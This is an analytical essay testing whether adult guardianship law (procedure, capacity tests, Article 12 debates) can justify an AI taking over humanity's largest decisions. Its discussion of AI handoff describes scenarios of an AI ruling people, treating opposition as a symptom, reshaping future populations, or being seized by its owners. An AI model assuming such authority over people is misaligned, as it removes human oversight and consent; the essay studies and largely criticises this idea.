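# Where the comparison between adult guardianship and AI stewardship of humanity breaks down

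## How adult guardianship works and why it is applied to AI

Adult guardianship is a legal arrangement in which a court authorizes a guardian to make some or all decisions for an adult who cannot make them alone, usually because of dementia, brain injury, severe mental illness or intellectual disability. American lawyers often call the guardian a "conservator" when the authority covers money, and English lawyers say "deputy". The adult is called the ward, though many newer statutes avoid the word.

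Adult guardianship is a drastic measure to impose on someone who has done nothing wrong. A guardian with full powers can decide where the ward lives and which treatment she receives, and the ward can lose most of her legal rights in one afternoon. Courts allow this because some people come to serious harm without a guardian, and because a long procedure separates the first complaint from the loss of any right.

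Some writers on advanced AI imagine a future in which an AI system has the authority to make humanity's largest decisions for humanity's benefit. This report calls this AI stewardship. One way to defend it is to compare the AI to a guardian and humanity to a ward. Whether that comparison works depends on what makes guardianship acceptable in ordinary cases.

### One case, from petition to restoration

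Ruth, a hypothetical 81-year-old woman, has dementia and lives alone. She leaves her bills unopened, and the electricity company has already cut her off once. She takes her heart tablets twice on some days and not at all on others. Her daughter Helen wants a court to appoint her as Ruth's guardian.

In the United States, each state writes its own guardianship law. The Uniform Law Commission, which drafts model state laws, approved its latest model, the Uniform Guardianship, Conservatorship, and Other Protective Arrangements Act (UGCOPAA), in 2017. In a summary of the act, the commission counted nineteen states with some version of its guardianship law. The Hawaii House of Representatives' *Relating to the Uniform Guardianship, Conservatorship, and Other Protective Arrangements Act* (2023), a bill to adopt the 2017 model, lays out the procedure in detail. Strictly, Ruth would need a conservator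 for her unpaid bills and a guardian for her tablets, but one court can hear both matters together.

Anyone with an interest in Ruth's welfare, including Ruth herself, may file the petition. Helen has to describe what her mother cannot manage, which milder measures the family has tried or considered, and why they would not be enough. Such measures include a power of attorney, by which Ruth would choose her own agent, or a representative payee, who would receive her benefits and spend them on her needs. If Helen wants full guardianship, she must explain why a limited one would not be enough. She must also list anyone who has routinely helped Ruth with decisions in the past six months, so the judge might learn, for example, that a neighbour has been reading her the post.

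Somebody must then serve the petition on Ruth in person, with a plain-language notice of the hearing in at least 16-point type. Ruth cannot waive the notice, and the court cannot grant the petition without it.

Next the court appoints an examiner, who interviews Ruth, explains how a guardian could affect her life, visits her home and asks what she thinks of Helen as a candidate. The examiner's report lists which tasks Ruth can manage now, which she could manage with more support and which she cannot manage at all. A physician, psychologist or social worker may also evaluate her, but only if the evaluator has no stake in the outcome. Ruth may refuse to take part.

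If Ruth has a lawyer, the lawyer's job is to argue for what Ruth wants, even if the lawyer thinks Helen is right. States differ on who gets a lawyer. *New uniform law expands protections in adult guardianship proceedings* (National Coalition for a Civil Right to Counsel, 2017) reports that the model act offered states a choice between providing a lawyer on request and providing one in every case, whatever the person's means.

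The hearing cannot normally go ahead unless Ruth attends. She can call witnesses, question the examiner and demand a jury on whether any basis for a guardian exists. To appoint one, the judge needs clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than is usual in civil cases, of two things. The first is that Ruth cannot meet essential requirements for her health, safety or self-care because she is unable to take in and evaluate information, or make or communicate decisions, even with support. The second is that no less restrictive alternative can meet her needs. Doctors supply evidence on the first point, but they do not decide the case. Washington's legislators described the finding as "a legal decision, not a medical decision" in the text reproduced by WomensLaw's *11.130.265. Basis for appointment of guardian for adult*.

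Suppose the judge grants part of Helen's request. The judge cannot make a full order if a limited one would be enough, so Helen receives authority over medical care and the household bills, and Ruth keeps authority over everything else. Ruth also keeps her right to vote unless the judge finds that she cannot communicate, even with support, a specific desire to take part in voting. Helen had to disclose any bankruptcy and any relevant criminal conviction. If Ruth had nominated someone else, that person would have had priority over her daughter, although the judge could still have passed over the nominee in Ruth's best interest. An employee of a care home where Ruth lived could have served only if they were a relative.

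Helen now has sixty days to file a plan for Ruth's care and a first report, and must then report at least once a year. The reports cover Ruth's condition, what Helen did for her, how far Ruth took part in decisions, the funds Helen holds and whether Ruth still needs a guardian. Ruth gets a copy and may object. The judge must review every report and can order an investigation, change Helen's powers or remove her, though courts may not always do this well in practice. Some limits would apply even if Helen were a full guardian. Without a court order, she could keep an old friend away from Ruth for at most seven business days, and only if she had good cause to fear significant harm.

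Dementia seldom reverses, but some of Ruth's confusion might. If a bad combination of medicines caused much of it, and she can handle her own treatment again, Helen must tell the court immediately. Ruth can also choose a lawyer and ask the court herself to narrow or end the guardianship. Ending a guardianship and returning the ward's right to decide is called restoration, and the guardian's plan must include any goals for reaching it.

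*Protective Orders and Limited Guardianships* (Kohn and English, 2022) describes a practice that falls short of the 2017 act. Nina Kohn was reporter to the committee that drafted the act, and David English chaired it. They trace limited guardianship to the campaigns of the 1960s and 1970s against the involuntary commitment of psychiatric patients. Idaho seems to have passed the first statute in 1976, and by 1987 more than forty states had one. Yet the best available evidence suggests that the vast majority of guardianships are still full. Kohn and English conclude that a stated preference for limited orders changes little unless petitioners and judges also have incentives to use them, which explains why the act requires Helen's petition to answer so many questions. Anyone who appeals to guardianship for moral authority should therefore specify whether they mean guardianship as the statute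 describes it or the kind most American wards get.

If Ruth had lived in Leeds, the Mental Capacity Act 2005, which covers England and Wales, would have applied to her case. The Act presumes that every adult has decision-making capacity, meaning the ability to understand, weigh and communicate a particular decision at a particular time. Ruth might well be able to decide who visits her but not whether to sell her house. An unwise choice does not by itself show incapacity, and others must take all practicable steps to help her decide before treating her as incapable.

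Much of Ruth's daily care in Leeds would not need a court. The law protects carers who reasonably believe that she lacks capacity for a decision and who act in her best interests. To control the bank account, Helen would apply to the Court of Protection, a specialist court. Its judges should prefer making a single decision themselves to appointing a deputy. If they do appoint one, they must keep the deputy's powers as narrow and as brief as is reasonably practicable. As deputy, Helen would have no authority over any matter that she had reason to believe Ruth could decide for herself, so on a good day Ruth would regain authority over the decisions she could make. Nobody could vote or consent to a marriage on Ruth's behalf.

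### What should guide the guardian's decisions

Ruth has sent forty dollars a month to an animal shelter for twenty years, but her income now barely covers the heating. Should Helen cancel the payment?

Under the standard of substituted judgment, Helen decides as Ruth would have decided, based on what Ruth has said, valued and done. If Ruth always went without things to keep up the donation, that is strong evidence for continuing it. Under the standard of best interests, Helen chooses what is best for Ruth overall, and a warm flat probably takes priority over the donation.

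Under the uniform act, substituted judgment comes first. Helen may turn to best interests only if she cannot work out what Ruth would have chosen, or if that choice would unreasonably harm Ruth or endanger her welfare or finances. Kohn and English recount that experts met at the Wingspread conference centre in 1988 in response to a critical Associated Press series on guardianship, and that one of their main recommendations was to give priority to the ward's own choices. In England and Wales, whoever decides for Ruth must always act in her best interests, but must consider her past and present wishes, feelings, beliefs and values. The two laws will often lead to the same decision, but they differ when the evidence of what Ruth would have wanted is clear and what she wanted was somewhat bad for her.

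Helen decides whichever standard she follows, and lawyers call any such arrangement substituted decision-making. In supported decision-making, Ruth decides with help from people she has chosen. They explain the letter from the bank, go through the likely consequences with her and help her tell the bank her answer. Under the uniform act, a judge must rule out this and other less restrictive alternatives before appointing anyone. A more radical view is that supported decision-making should replace guardianship altogether.

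### The dispute over Article 12

A United Nations committee supports that view. Article 12 of the 2006 Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities gives disabled people legal capacity on an equal basis with everyone else. Legal capacity means the standing to hold rights and to exercise them through decisions that the law recognises. States that join the treaty must provide the support people need to exercise this capacity.

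In 2014 the Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, the expert body that monitors the treaty, published its interpretation of it in General Comment No. 1. The Committee separated legal capacity from mental capacity, which is a person's skill at making decisions. That skill varies among disabled and non-disabled people alike, and in the Committee's view a lack of it never justifies taking away someone's legal standing. The Committee regarded tests of mental capacity as discriminatory in practice and doubted that assessors can judge the inner workings of another person's mind. It concluded that states should replace substituted decision-making with support, and that offering support while keeping guardianship in reserve is not enough. If significant efforts fail to establish what a person wants, the Committee said, those around her should follow the best interpretation of her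 will and preferences, which would replace best interests as the standard for adults.

Many governments and scholars reject this reading. Australia and Canada had declared when they ratified the treaty that they understood it to permit substituted decisions with safeguards, and Canada reserved the right to keep using such decisions. The United Kingdom ratified the treaty and still has the Mental Capacity Act. The United States signed the treaty but never ratified it. A general comment carries weight, but it does not bind states as the treaty does, and the treaty does not expressly ban guardianship. Critics also point to Article 12's safeguards, which require measures to be proportionate, short and open to regular independent review. These look like limits on a power to decide for someone. The Committee's defenders answer that support needs safeguards too, since a helper can bully or manipulate.

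The harder disagreement is about people who cannot make a decision even with support. Some years from now, Ruth might be unable to speak or respond to questions when doctors need a decision about surgery. Someone else would have to decide, and critics say that relying on a "best interpretation" of her will is substituted judgment under a new name. Defenders reply that the name matters because Ruth keeps her legal standing and Helen's own opinion of what is good for her no longer counts. The critics seem to be right about the surgery, since someone other than Ruth makes the choice, whatever the law calls it. The Committee's case is much stronger for Ruth as she is at 81, when a patient helper and an automatic payment might make most of the court order unnecessary.

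If the Committee is right, guardianship is an injustice that states should phase out, and it can't support the case for AI stewardship. So anyone who defends the comparison has to side with the governments that accept substituted decisions as a last resort.

### The argument for an AI guardian

The benevolent-guardian argument holds that an able and loyal AI may decide for humanity for the same reasons that let a guardian decide for an incapable adult. Set out in steps, it runs:

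1. A guardian may make certain decisions for an adult who cannot make them well enough to protect her basic interests, if no milder help would be enough and the guardian is able and loyal.
2. Humanity cannot make certain decisions, for instance about war or about very powerful technology, well enough to protect its basic interests.
3. No milder help, such as advice from AI or better human institutions, would be enough.
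4. An AI system could make those decisions well and be loyal to humanity.
5. No difference between the two cases removes what justifies guardianship in the first.
6. Therefore such an AI may make those decisions for humanity.

The argument is a reconstruction. Several writers make points similar to parts of it, but none of the writers discussed here compares an AI to a court-appointed guardian.

*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (2026) makes the fullest recent case for giving AI systems this kind of authority. Matthew Adelstein, a former visiting scholar at the research organisation Forethought, wrote it under the pseudonym Bentham's Bulldog. He argues that humans should eventually let AIs make most high-stakes decisions, because AIs could be more virtuous than people, far more intelligent, and quick enough to respond to threats that develop faster than any human can think. Before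 the handoff, he says, people should have strong evidence that the AIs are not secretly scheming, have coherent preferences, remain willing to revise their values, and have already done well in lower-stakes roles, such as running a company.

Much of this would support premises 2 and 4, humanity's poor judgment and the AI's good judgment. But Adelstein's own comparison is with representative democracy, in which voters hand power to the people they elect, and Ruth did not elect Helen. The AI he wants would also not be exactly loyal to humanity, because it would do what it concluded was morally best, even where that was far from present human values, and would give weight to enormous numbers of possible digital minds. A guardian who spent Ruth's savings on the greatest good of all sentient beings would soon have to justify it to a judge. Adelstein also suggests a compromise in which humans keep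 the resources near them and the AIs optimise the more distant parts of space, which is closer to what a ward could expect.

In a forum comment under a post by the gears to ascension (2023), *"Benevolent [ie, Ruler] AI is a bad idea" and a suggested alternative*, Viliam suggested a more modest version. Viliam cited the wars in Ukraine and in Israel and Palestine as evidence that humans coordinate badly even when most of them are decent, and suggested that an AI could perhaps stop people from murdering and torturing each other and otherwise leave them alone. This resembles a limited order more than a full one. But Helen's powers stay limited because a court is stronger than she is, while the AI, as Viliam recognized, would need more power than any group that wanted to do the murdering.

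Others have compared a superintelligence to a parent and humanity to a child. In this comparison, the AI protects people from disaster, lets them make small mistakes and steps back as they mature. This is more attractive than guardianship because parents expect to become unnecessary. It also assumes that humanity will mature as children do, which nobody knows. Parents can rely on the experience of billions of children who grew up on roughly the same timetable, but there is no precedent for humanity growing up under supervision.

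The Cambridge philosophers Price and Vold come to the same subject through a concern about safety. They observe that humans treat each other and other creatures badly, so a powerful machine that merely copied human conduct would be dangerous. We should therefore want machines that are ethically better than we are. But such machines might begin to police us, and people who defer to moral guides may give up part of their autonomy. Price and Vold do not recommend AI rule, and they wonder whether anyone would want "a life in a well-curated moral zoo". They point out that the trade-off already arises on a small scale, since an AI that allocated health-care resources more fairly than doctors do would also take away some of the doctors' discretion.

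Miya Perry, a psychology researcher and executive coach, rejects the whole project of building a benevolent AI ruler. In *Benevolent AI Is a Bad Idea*, Perry (2023) argues that the hope for such a ruler comes from a fear that people are too stupid, evil or insane to decide their own fate, and she distrusts any rescue "premised on the belief that humans essentially suck". She also denies that human values form a fixed list that a machine could learn and carry out. What people call their values depends on experience and circumstance, and a new environment will bring out preferences they did not know they had. If she is right, an AI that tried to decide as humanity would have decided might have no settled answer to find.

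Perry's alternative is a chatbot that asks a miserable young man why he feels miserable, helps him notice the pattern in his own reactions and gives no advice. In guardianship terms, this is supported decision-making. Her objection bears on premise 3 as much as on premise 2, because even somebody who thinks humanity decides badly can ask whether anyone has seriously tried to help it decide better. But her reply works at too small a scale to meet Viliam's concern, since a tool that helps one man understand his friendships does nothing to stop an army. The gears to ascension, who hosted that discussion, attacked premise 4 instead, arguing that most attempts to build a benevolent ruler would probably produce one that was not benevolent, so it would be better never to design an AI to rule at all.

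*Types of Handoff to AIs* (Kokotajlo, 2026) distinguishes handing off decisions, where AIs act on their own authority, from handing off trust, where people rely on AIs that could betray them. A ward hands off both, and guardianship law has a check for each. The limited order restricts which decisions Helen makes, and the annual review means that Ruth does not have to rely on Helen's good character alone. Premise 1, as defenders of AI stewardship would like to use it, mentions only an able and loyal guardian and leaves out the judge, the examiner, Ruth's lawyer and the yearly report. The main question is whether the argument still works without them.

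### How to test the comparison

A difference between adult guardianship and AI stewardship counts against the benevolent-guardian argument only if it removes something that helped to justify guardianship. For example, humanity has billions of members and no medical diagnosis, and an AI has no childhood memories of its ward. People often attack an analogy by listing such differences, but the list proves little because any two cases differ somewhere.

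The notice that Ruth receives is in sixteen-point type so that she knows what is about to happen while she can still oppose it. AI stewardship would not need large type, but that purpose matters at least as much when the proposed ward is humanity, and a defender of AI stewardship would have to find some other way to achieve it.

Each stage of the case can be tested in the same way, by establishing what it contributes to the justification and then looking for something that could make the same contribution when an AI is the guardian and humanity the ward. Sometimes the lesson will stand as it is, and sometimes, as with the notice, it will need a substitute. If there is no substitute, the lesson fails and the argument loses whatever support it drew from that stage. The argument may survive one such loss, just as a judge with a thorough examiner's report could manage without the neighbour's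 testimony. But some parts of the procedure depend on others, and Helen's annual report would be worth very little if no judge had the power to act on it.

The test also has to compare like with like. Comparing a flawless imaginary AI with the worst human guardians would be as unfair as comparing the conscientious Helen of the statute with a chatbot that makes up facts. Kohn and English warn that some wards are exploited by "misguided or unscrupulous guardians".

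Some differences favour the AI. Much of guardianship law exists because guardians are people with interests of their own. Under the Hawaii House of Representatives bill, Helen must report any business ties with those she pays on Ruth's behalf, and anything of more than trivial value that she or her close family receives from Ruth's suppliers. The court must also approve her fees. An AI need not want the ward's money. It has no debts and no relatives who could profit from Ruth's spending, and its builders could record everything it does. If a rule serves only to restrain a guardian's greed, an AI without greed has a stronger case than Helen on that point, and the rule can be dropped.

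An AI's owners may want the money or the power. Readers of Forethought's newsletter raised this objection with Adelstein. One of them argued that states and large companies control AI systems and can rewrite an AI's whole character, which nobody can yet do to a person, so whoever held that control would capture every institution the AI ran. Adelstein answered that he favours a handoff only to wise and virtuous AIs, and that an AI controlled by a giant corporation presumably would not qualify. The reader replied that a company could build a virtuous AI, wait for the handoff and then seize control of it. Adelstein's conditions do not obviously rule this out, since they concern what the AI is like before the handoff. A judge who vets Helen can check her debts and criminal record, and does not have to find out whether someone else could rewrite her character.

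## Whether humanity can be a ward

The guardianship order names Ruth, so Helen knows whose good she must pursue. This also limits the damage if the judge is wrong, since only Ruth loses any rights. The same person bears the loss and gets the benefit, because Ruth gives up control of her tablets and then gets the right dose. A judge who took away Ruth's rights to protect her neighbour would be misusing guardianship.

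Like a guardianship order, an order for AI stewardship would have to name a ward. It could list some eight billion people, or it could name humanity, as a lawsuit names a company. But naming humanity makes sense only if humanity is a single entity that can have a guardian.

### What makes a group an agent

Philosophers use the term "group agent" for a group organised so that it can hold aims and judgments of its own and act on them. A trade union, for example, can keep to its own plan after every founding member has retired. A crowd leaving a stadium has no such plan, only the separate plans of the people in it.

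Christian List and Philip Pettit gave a well-known account of group agents in a 2011 book. According to *A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency* (2016), they require any agent, whether a person or a group, to have beliefs about how things are, to have desires or preferences, and to be able to process both and act on them. They think companies, governments, churches and universities can meet all these requirements.

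These conditions are modest enough for a simple robot to meet. Pettit (2023), in *Five elements of group agency*, describes one that scans a table top and stands fallen bottles upright. It counts as an agent because it keeps pursuing its goal as the bottles and their positions change. Strangers on a beach who form a human chain to reach a drowning child are not a group agent, even if they save the child, because nothing about them as a group determines what they would have done if the child had been hanging from a crumbling cliff. A company, by contrast, has procedures for deciding what to do in new situations.

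For human groups, Pettit adds that members must knowingly go along with the parts the group gives them, though they may do so unwillingly, like a worker who takes a bad job to avoid starving. The group also needs a voice, either an authorised spokesperson or a procedure that produces one, so that it can make and keep commitments. Pettit counts states as group agents.

Humanity looks more like the people on the beach. If astronomers found an asteroid that would hit the Earth in twenty years, one could make a fair guess at what NASA or the Chinese government would do. But no procedure would settle what humanity would do, and nobody has the authority to promise anything on its behalf. The United Nations comes closest, but its members are states, and they can ignore most of what its General Assembly resolves.

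### Why counting votes is not enough

We might try to find out what humanity thinks by asking everyone and going with the majority. Suppose a world assembly of 300 delegates, in three equal blocs, must decide whether to ban laboratory research that could produce a dangerous virus. The delegates all agree that they should adopt the ban if and only if the threat is severe and the ban would work. They vote on each question separately.

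| | Is the threat severe? | Would the ban work? | Adopt the ban? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloc A (100) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bloc B (100) | Yes | No | No |
| Bloc C (100) | No | Yes | No |
| Assembly (300) | Yes, 200 to 100 | Yes, 200 to 100 | No, 200 to 100 |

Bloc B thinks laboratories would evade the ban, and Bloc C thinks the virus is a minor danger. Each delegate is consistent, but the assembly has accepted both reasons for the ban, agreed that they are sufficient, and still rejected it.

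Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. *Paradoxes*, an introduction to the theory of how groups combine judgments, traces the recent interest in it to a legal example that Kornhauser and Sager published in 1986. Three judges must decide whether a defendant broke a contract. Two find that he had a duty not to do something, and a different pair find that he did it, but only one judge finds both and so holds him liable. The defendant loses if the court votes on the reasons and lets the verdict follow, but wins if it votes only on the verdict. Likewise, the assembly could adopt or reject the ban depending on how it votes, without any delegate changing her mind.

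A different way of counting votes would not solve the problem in general. In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, List and Pettit (2004) discuss their earlier proof that no procedure generally produces consistent collective judgments while meeting certain minimal conditions. Roughly, the procedure must accept any consistent set of opinions from each member, give each member the same weight, and apply the same rule to every question. A group that wants to be consistent has to relax at least one of these conditions. For example, the assembly could always vote on the reasons first and accept that they will sometimes lead to a conclusion most members reject.

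Adding up everyone's opinions may not produce an opinion that humanity holds. An AI that polled the whole world could find majorities for contradictory things, and its choice of questions could decide the answer. But the dilemma does not prove that humanity could never be an agent, because parliaments and appeal courts face the same problem and cope by adopting rules about what to vote on and when.

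The dilemma is also poor evidence that humanity is incapable. Suppose Ruth told the examiner that she should pay any bill that is due and she can afford, agreed that the electricity bill was both, and then denied that she should pay it. The examiner would worry about her reasoning. No delegate in the assembly has reasoned like that, and the contradiction appears only when someone adds up the votes.

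### Whether humanity qualifies

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord thinks it is useful to treat humanity as an agent anyway. In *Why it's time for a new ethical perspective on humanity*, he compares it to an adolescent. Our species is about 200,000 years old, and a typical species lasts about a million. Like a teenager, we have become strong enough to get into serious trouble but are still careless about risk. Ord grants that humanity "is not a coherent agent", because people disagree deeply and constantly compete. But he says this is true of all collective agents, and we still talk about a company's interests or a country's priorities.

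This reply is too quick, because a company has a board that can settle disagreements among its managers, and humanity has no equivalent. But the objection does not undermine Ord's main purpose, which is to get people to ask what they could accomplish together and what they are jointly responsible for. They can ask that without being parts of one agent. Although Ord regrets that humanity lacks "a caring guardian", he does not call for a ruler, and concludes that humanity will have to grow up fast on its own.

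Anders Sandberg (2025) makes a stronger claim in *Civilizational Virtue, Civilizational Autonomy, and Existential Risks*, arguing that humanity does show collective agency. He considers the objection that history on the largest scale follows fixed patterns whatever individuals intend, much as the pressure of a gas does not depend on the path of any one molecule. Sandberg replies that small events can have enormous effects. In 1944, for example, the people who met at Bretton Woods set up the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, and the result depended on their particular ideas and a fair amount of chance.

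Bretton Woods is good evidence that the future of the world economy was open, but weaker evidence that humanity chose that future, since delegates of some governments made the choice. Sandberg's example of the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, is better. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined, and the treaty has procedures for adjusting its targets as the science changes. The world's governments therefore came close to acting as one agent on ozone. But Sandberg calls humanity's present capacity for autonomy "questionable", because no institution has enough control over what states do. He thinks humanity might become an autonomous agent later, perhaps with AI helping to coordinate it.

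Other philosophers think it is a mistake to treat humanity as an agent. In *What 'We'?*, Lawford-Smith (2015) discusses the common claim that "we" must stop climate change or end poverty. She argues that a group can have a duty only if it can act, which requires three things. Somebody must establish common goals that do not conflict, along with a procedure for assigning roles. At least two people must intend to let the goals and the procedure guide their decisions. And somebody must assign the roles. A founder and one follower could meet these conditions, but humanity does not. Lawford-Smith concludes that people should become more responsive to what others around them are doing, or build groups that can act, instead of assigning duties to something that cannot carry them out.

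If she is right, premise 2 of the benevolent-guardian argument, that humanity cannot make certain decisions well enough, is misleading because humanity does not make those decisions. Governments start wars, and governments and companies decide which technologies to build. Someone who thinks these decisions are bad enough to justify a guardian should name those governments and companies in the petition. Both peoples and companies have been wards before.

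Collins's *Abilities and Obligations* separates what a group can do from what it has a duty to do. Collins holds that a group is an agent only if there is a commitment to making its beliefs and preferences consistent. A group without that commitment is still able to produce an outcome if each member can do something that belongs to a pattern of behaviour across the group, and the pattern would reliably produce the outcome. People who buy and sell milk can standardise its price without trying to. Humanity is able to make the Earth uninhabitable, and is probably able to limit global warming. However, fifty philosophers at a conference are not able to all hit the bullseye at darts tonight, because even if they all threw, they would succeed only by a fluke.

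Collins argues that only something that can make decisions can have duties. If every person on Earth decided to help stop climate change, each decision would still belong to the person who made it, and saying that humanity had also decided would explain nothing more. A group can let the majority decide if it has a rule for doing so, but a group with that rule already has the commitment that makes it an agent.

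Collins's distinction helps explain why AI stewardship can look so much like guardianship. Humanity may fail to avoid some disasters that it could avoid. If Collins is right, bad judgment wouldn't explain that failure, because nobody has exercised any judgment on humanity's behalf. But it is still easy to blame bad judgment, as with Ruth's unpaid bills.

### A test based on prediction

A looser standard for counting a group as an agent considers only what the group does, not how it is organised. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) counts a group as a collective agent if we can predict its behaviour by treating its joint actions as rational and directed at a goal. The test is whether a simple model, with the group as one agent, gives the same predictions as a detailed model of many decision-makers who affect one another, including predictions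 about what would happen if somebody intervened.

They tried this on a simulated world of five countries and 1,000 citizens. Citizens benefit from their own country's pollution up to a point and suffer from the world's total, and each country sets its pollution level by a vote. They changed the citizens' preferences, as a tax or a campaign might, and checked how well a model that treated each country as a single agent predicted the new pollution levels. When each country adopted its median vote, the model's error was 88.6 per cent lower than that of a baseline that assumed no change. Under a more elaborate system that gives people a financial reason to vote honestly, it was 95.0 per cent lower. When one randomly chosen citizen decided for each country, the model did 9.3 per cent worse than the baseline. The simulation is deliberately unrealistic, but it shows that the same population can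 behave like an agent under one voting rule and not under another.

The researchers tested whether countries were agents, and did not test the world as a whole. Their formula makes it possible to work out what would happen. A country that pollutes by an amount *q*, in a world with total pollution *Q*, gets

*Aq* − *Bq*² − *DQ*²

where *A* and *B* describe its benefit from polluting and *D* its damage from the total. Take five identical countries with *A* = 2, *B* = 1 and *D* = 1. If each does what is best for itself given what the others do, each pollutes 1/6, and the total is 5/6, or about 0.83. The total that would be best for the five countries taken together is 5/26, or about 0.19. So this world does not behave like an agent that cares about all five countries.

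Together, the five countries do behave exactly like a single agent that counts the benefits of pollution in all five but the damage in only one. Such an agent would also choose 0.83. A test based on prediction might therefore count humanity as an agent, but this means less than it seems to, since Jørgensen and colleagues point out that anything counts as an agent if we may give it any goal we like. This agent would also be a very odd ward, because a guardian who decided as it would have decided would keep pollution at more than four times the best level for the people who live there. A guardian who aimed for that best level, 0.19, would be serving the five countries rather than the single agent.

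### One ward or eight billion

A defender of AI stewardship can reply that a ward does not have to be an agent. If Ruth fell into a coma, she could not plan or decide anything, and she would need a guardian more than ever. By the same reasoning, humanity's inability to decide might seem to strengthen the petition.

But treatment can still help or harm Ruth in a coma, and she has a lifetime of known wishes. She is a moral patient, meaning that her own welfare matters morally. It is much less clear that humanity is a moral patient apart from the people in it. Sandberg finds it hard to imagine a civilization suffering while its members are doing fine. If humanity has no welfare of its own, a guardian for humanity is a guardian for individual people, and the guardianship order has to list them.

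Most of the adults on that list would not need a guardian. They pay their bills and take their tablets, and a judge who heard their cases one at a time would dismiss each one. Showing that they decide badly together would not justify guardianship either. Suppose the thirty households on Ruth's street cannot agree to pay for a flood wall, and all their cellars flood. No court would respond by appointing thirty guardians, though the households may need a local authority with the power to build the wall and tax them for it.

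A guardian takes over decisions that would otherwise belong to the ward. A court has no reason to ask whether Ruth could set interest rates, because that decision is not hers. Whether the world should build a dangerous technology is likewise not a decision that belongs to any single person on the list. Capacity depends on the decision, so a defender could say that each of these people lacks capacity for the largest decisions, including this one, and perhaps nobody understands the question well enough. But a guardian still could not take the decision over from any one of them.

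The defender might therefore insist that humanity is one agent with a good of its own. In that case, its good can conflict with the good of its members. Sandberg gives the example of patience. A patient civilization might leave its coal in the ground for later generations, which could make the people alive now worse off. A guardian loyal only to the civilization would have no reason to consult them about this.

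The law gives Ruth several ways to object, but it has no rule for disagreement within a ward, because a ward is one person. If a billion people wanted to keep burning coal, guardianship law would give the AI no basis for deciding whether to treat their view as the ward's own, as that of an outvoted minority, or as a symptom of the ward's condition. The last would be the most dangerous, since any opposition to the guardian could then count as evidence that humanity needed one.

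Ruth lives with the result of whatever Helen chooses for her, even if some thinkers are right that a single mind is made up of smaller agents, which would make her a group too. She might want to stay at home when asked on Monday and to move in with Helen when asked on Tuesday, and Helen would have to weigh one wish against the other. But if Ruth gives up her house, she is also the one who gets the company and the hot meals. When an AI makes one generation poorer to protect another, the loss and the benefit fall on different people, and the poorer generation can fairly ask why it should be enough that humanity comes out ahead.

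### The comparison with states

States govern millions of people as a unit even though those people disagree about many things. A French citizen who voted against a tax still has to pay it. If a state can overrule people who disagree, it may seem that an AI that governed better could do the same.

The usual defence of the tax, however, doesn't assume that the French are incapable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Global Democracy* describes a modern state that has a monopoly on legitimate violence and the right to tax, and that earns its legitimacy by giving citizens an equal say in its laws. The reluctant taxpayer can vote again, stand for office, or campaign to repeal the tax. An AI might in principle govern on similar terms. Its defenders would then be relying on democratic consent, much as Adelstein does when he compares the handoff to electing representatives, and would no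 longer need the comparison with guardianship.

Many states give their people no such say. On Pettit's account, a dictatorship can still be a group agent if its subjects knowingly go along with it, however unwillingly. So showing that a group is an agent does not show that whoever speaks for it has any right to rule its members. This matters for Sandberg's suggestion that AI might one day help to unify humanity. If billions of people followed an AI's directions because they had no acceptable alternative, humanity might become a group agent for the first time, with the AI speaking for it. The AI would then have created its own ward, and nobody could have asked that ward beforehand whether it wanted a guardian.

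People who doubt that the world could be a democracy often say that it lacks a demos, a people united enough to govern itself. List and Koenig-Archibugi (2009), in *Can there be a global demos?*, use the theory of group agency to examine whether it could have one. Valentini, in *No Global Demos, No Global Democracy?*, examines four versions of the doubt and finds that none defeats the case for global democracy. If she is right, a divided humanity is a more serious problem for guardianship than for democracy, because a guardian has to know whose good to pursue, while voters can hold an election even if they disagree about what is good for them.

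### Children and future people

More than two billion people alive today are children, and many of the people today's decisions will affect have not been born. Neither group can vote or go to court on its own. The comparison with guardianship is most convincing for them, because someone else has to speak on their behalf.

Most children already have someone to make decisions for them. The law gives parents authority over a child because of what the child cannot yet do, and a court can appoint someone else if the parents fail badly. Even then, the parents keep control of their own bank accounts and can still vote. A child's incapacity justifies power over only the child's affairs, so it cannot justify putting every adult under an AI.

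Ord wants us to take the perspective of humanity as a whole, including the hundred billion people who came before us, the nearly eight billion alive when he was writing and the countless generations to come. The dead are unlikely wards, since a guardianship ends when the ward dies. Future people are better candidates, because we can harm them badly, they cannot object, and they have no parents yet to speak for them.

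Courts can already protect people who do not exist yet. When a family wants to change the terms of a trust, a judge can appoint someone to represent grandchildren who may be born later. The representative can object if the change would be unfair to them, but does not take over the lives of living relatives. An AI might do this job very well for future generations without anyone having to become a ward. It could identify the long-term harms of a policy and argue against it before whoever had to decide.

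Unlike an adult's guardian, an AI with authority over everyone would be acting for the living and the unborn at once. A lawyer whose two clients were fighting over the same house would have to stop acting for at least one of them, but the AI could not step aside when the interests of the living and the unborn conflicted. If it counted everyone equally over all of time, the living might be a tiny minority of its ward. Its decisions about war, energy and medicine would also affect which people were born and how many. It could therefore make its job easier by bringing about a future population that was easier to please, an option Helen does not have in looking after her mother.

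## Establishing incapacity without a standard of normal functioning

Even if a judge accepted humanity as a possible ward, the petitioner would still have to prove that humanity cannot make the decisions in question. In Ruth's case, most of the argument for guardianship depends on this proof. If Ruth could manage her own tablets, Helen would have no right to take over, even if Helen would manage them much better.

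### What the test requires

Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, Ruth is unable to make a decision if she cannot understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, or communicate her decision. Failing any one of these tests is enough, but Parliament set a fairly low standard for each. She understands the information if she can follow an explanation in simple words or pictures. She can still have capacity if she retains it only briefly. She can communicate her decision by any means, including sign language. The relevant information includes the foreseeable consequences of each choice and of making no choice at all. To decide whether to sell her house, for instance, Ruth has to understand that selling would mean living somewhere else, and what would probably happen if she stayed.

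American clinicians often use a similar list of four abilities, which Bromwich and Millum (2026) describe in *The Separate Grounds of Competence*: communicating a choice, understanding the information, appreciating what it means for one's own situation, and reasoning about the options. They think requiring all four is too demanding for some everyday decisions. Their example is Medhi, a man with moderate dementia who has given blood for many years. A nurse offers him the chance to give plasma instead, and he can't remember the difference long enough to compare the two. On the four-abilities model, he then can't consent to giving blood, although he knows what it involves and wants to do it. Medhi is also convinced that an early trial of a cancer drug will cure him, when its main purpose is to find out what the drug does to the body. Few people would let him enroll in that trial on his own.

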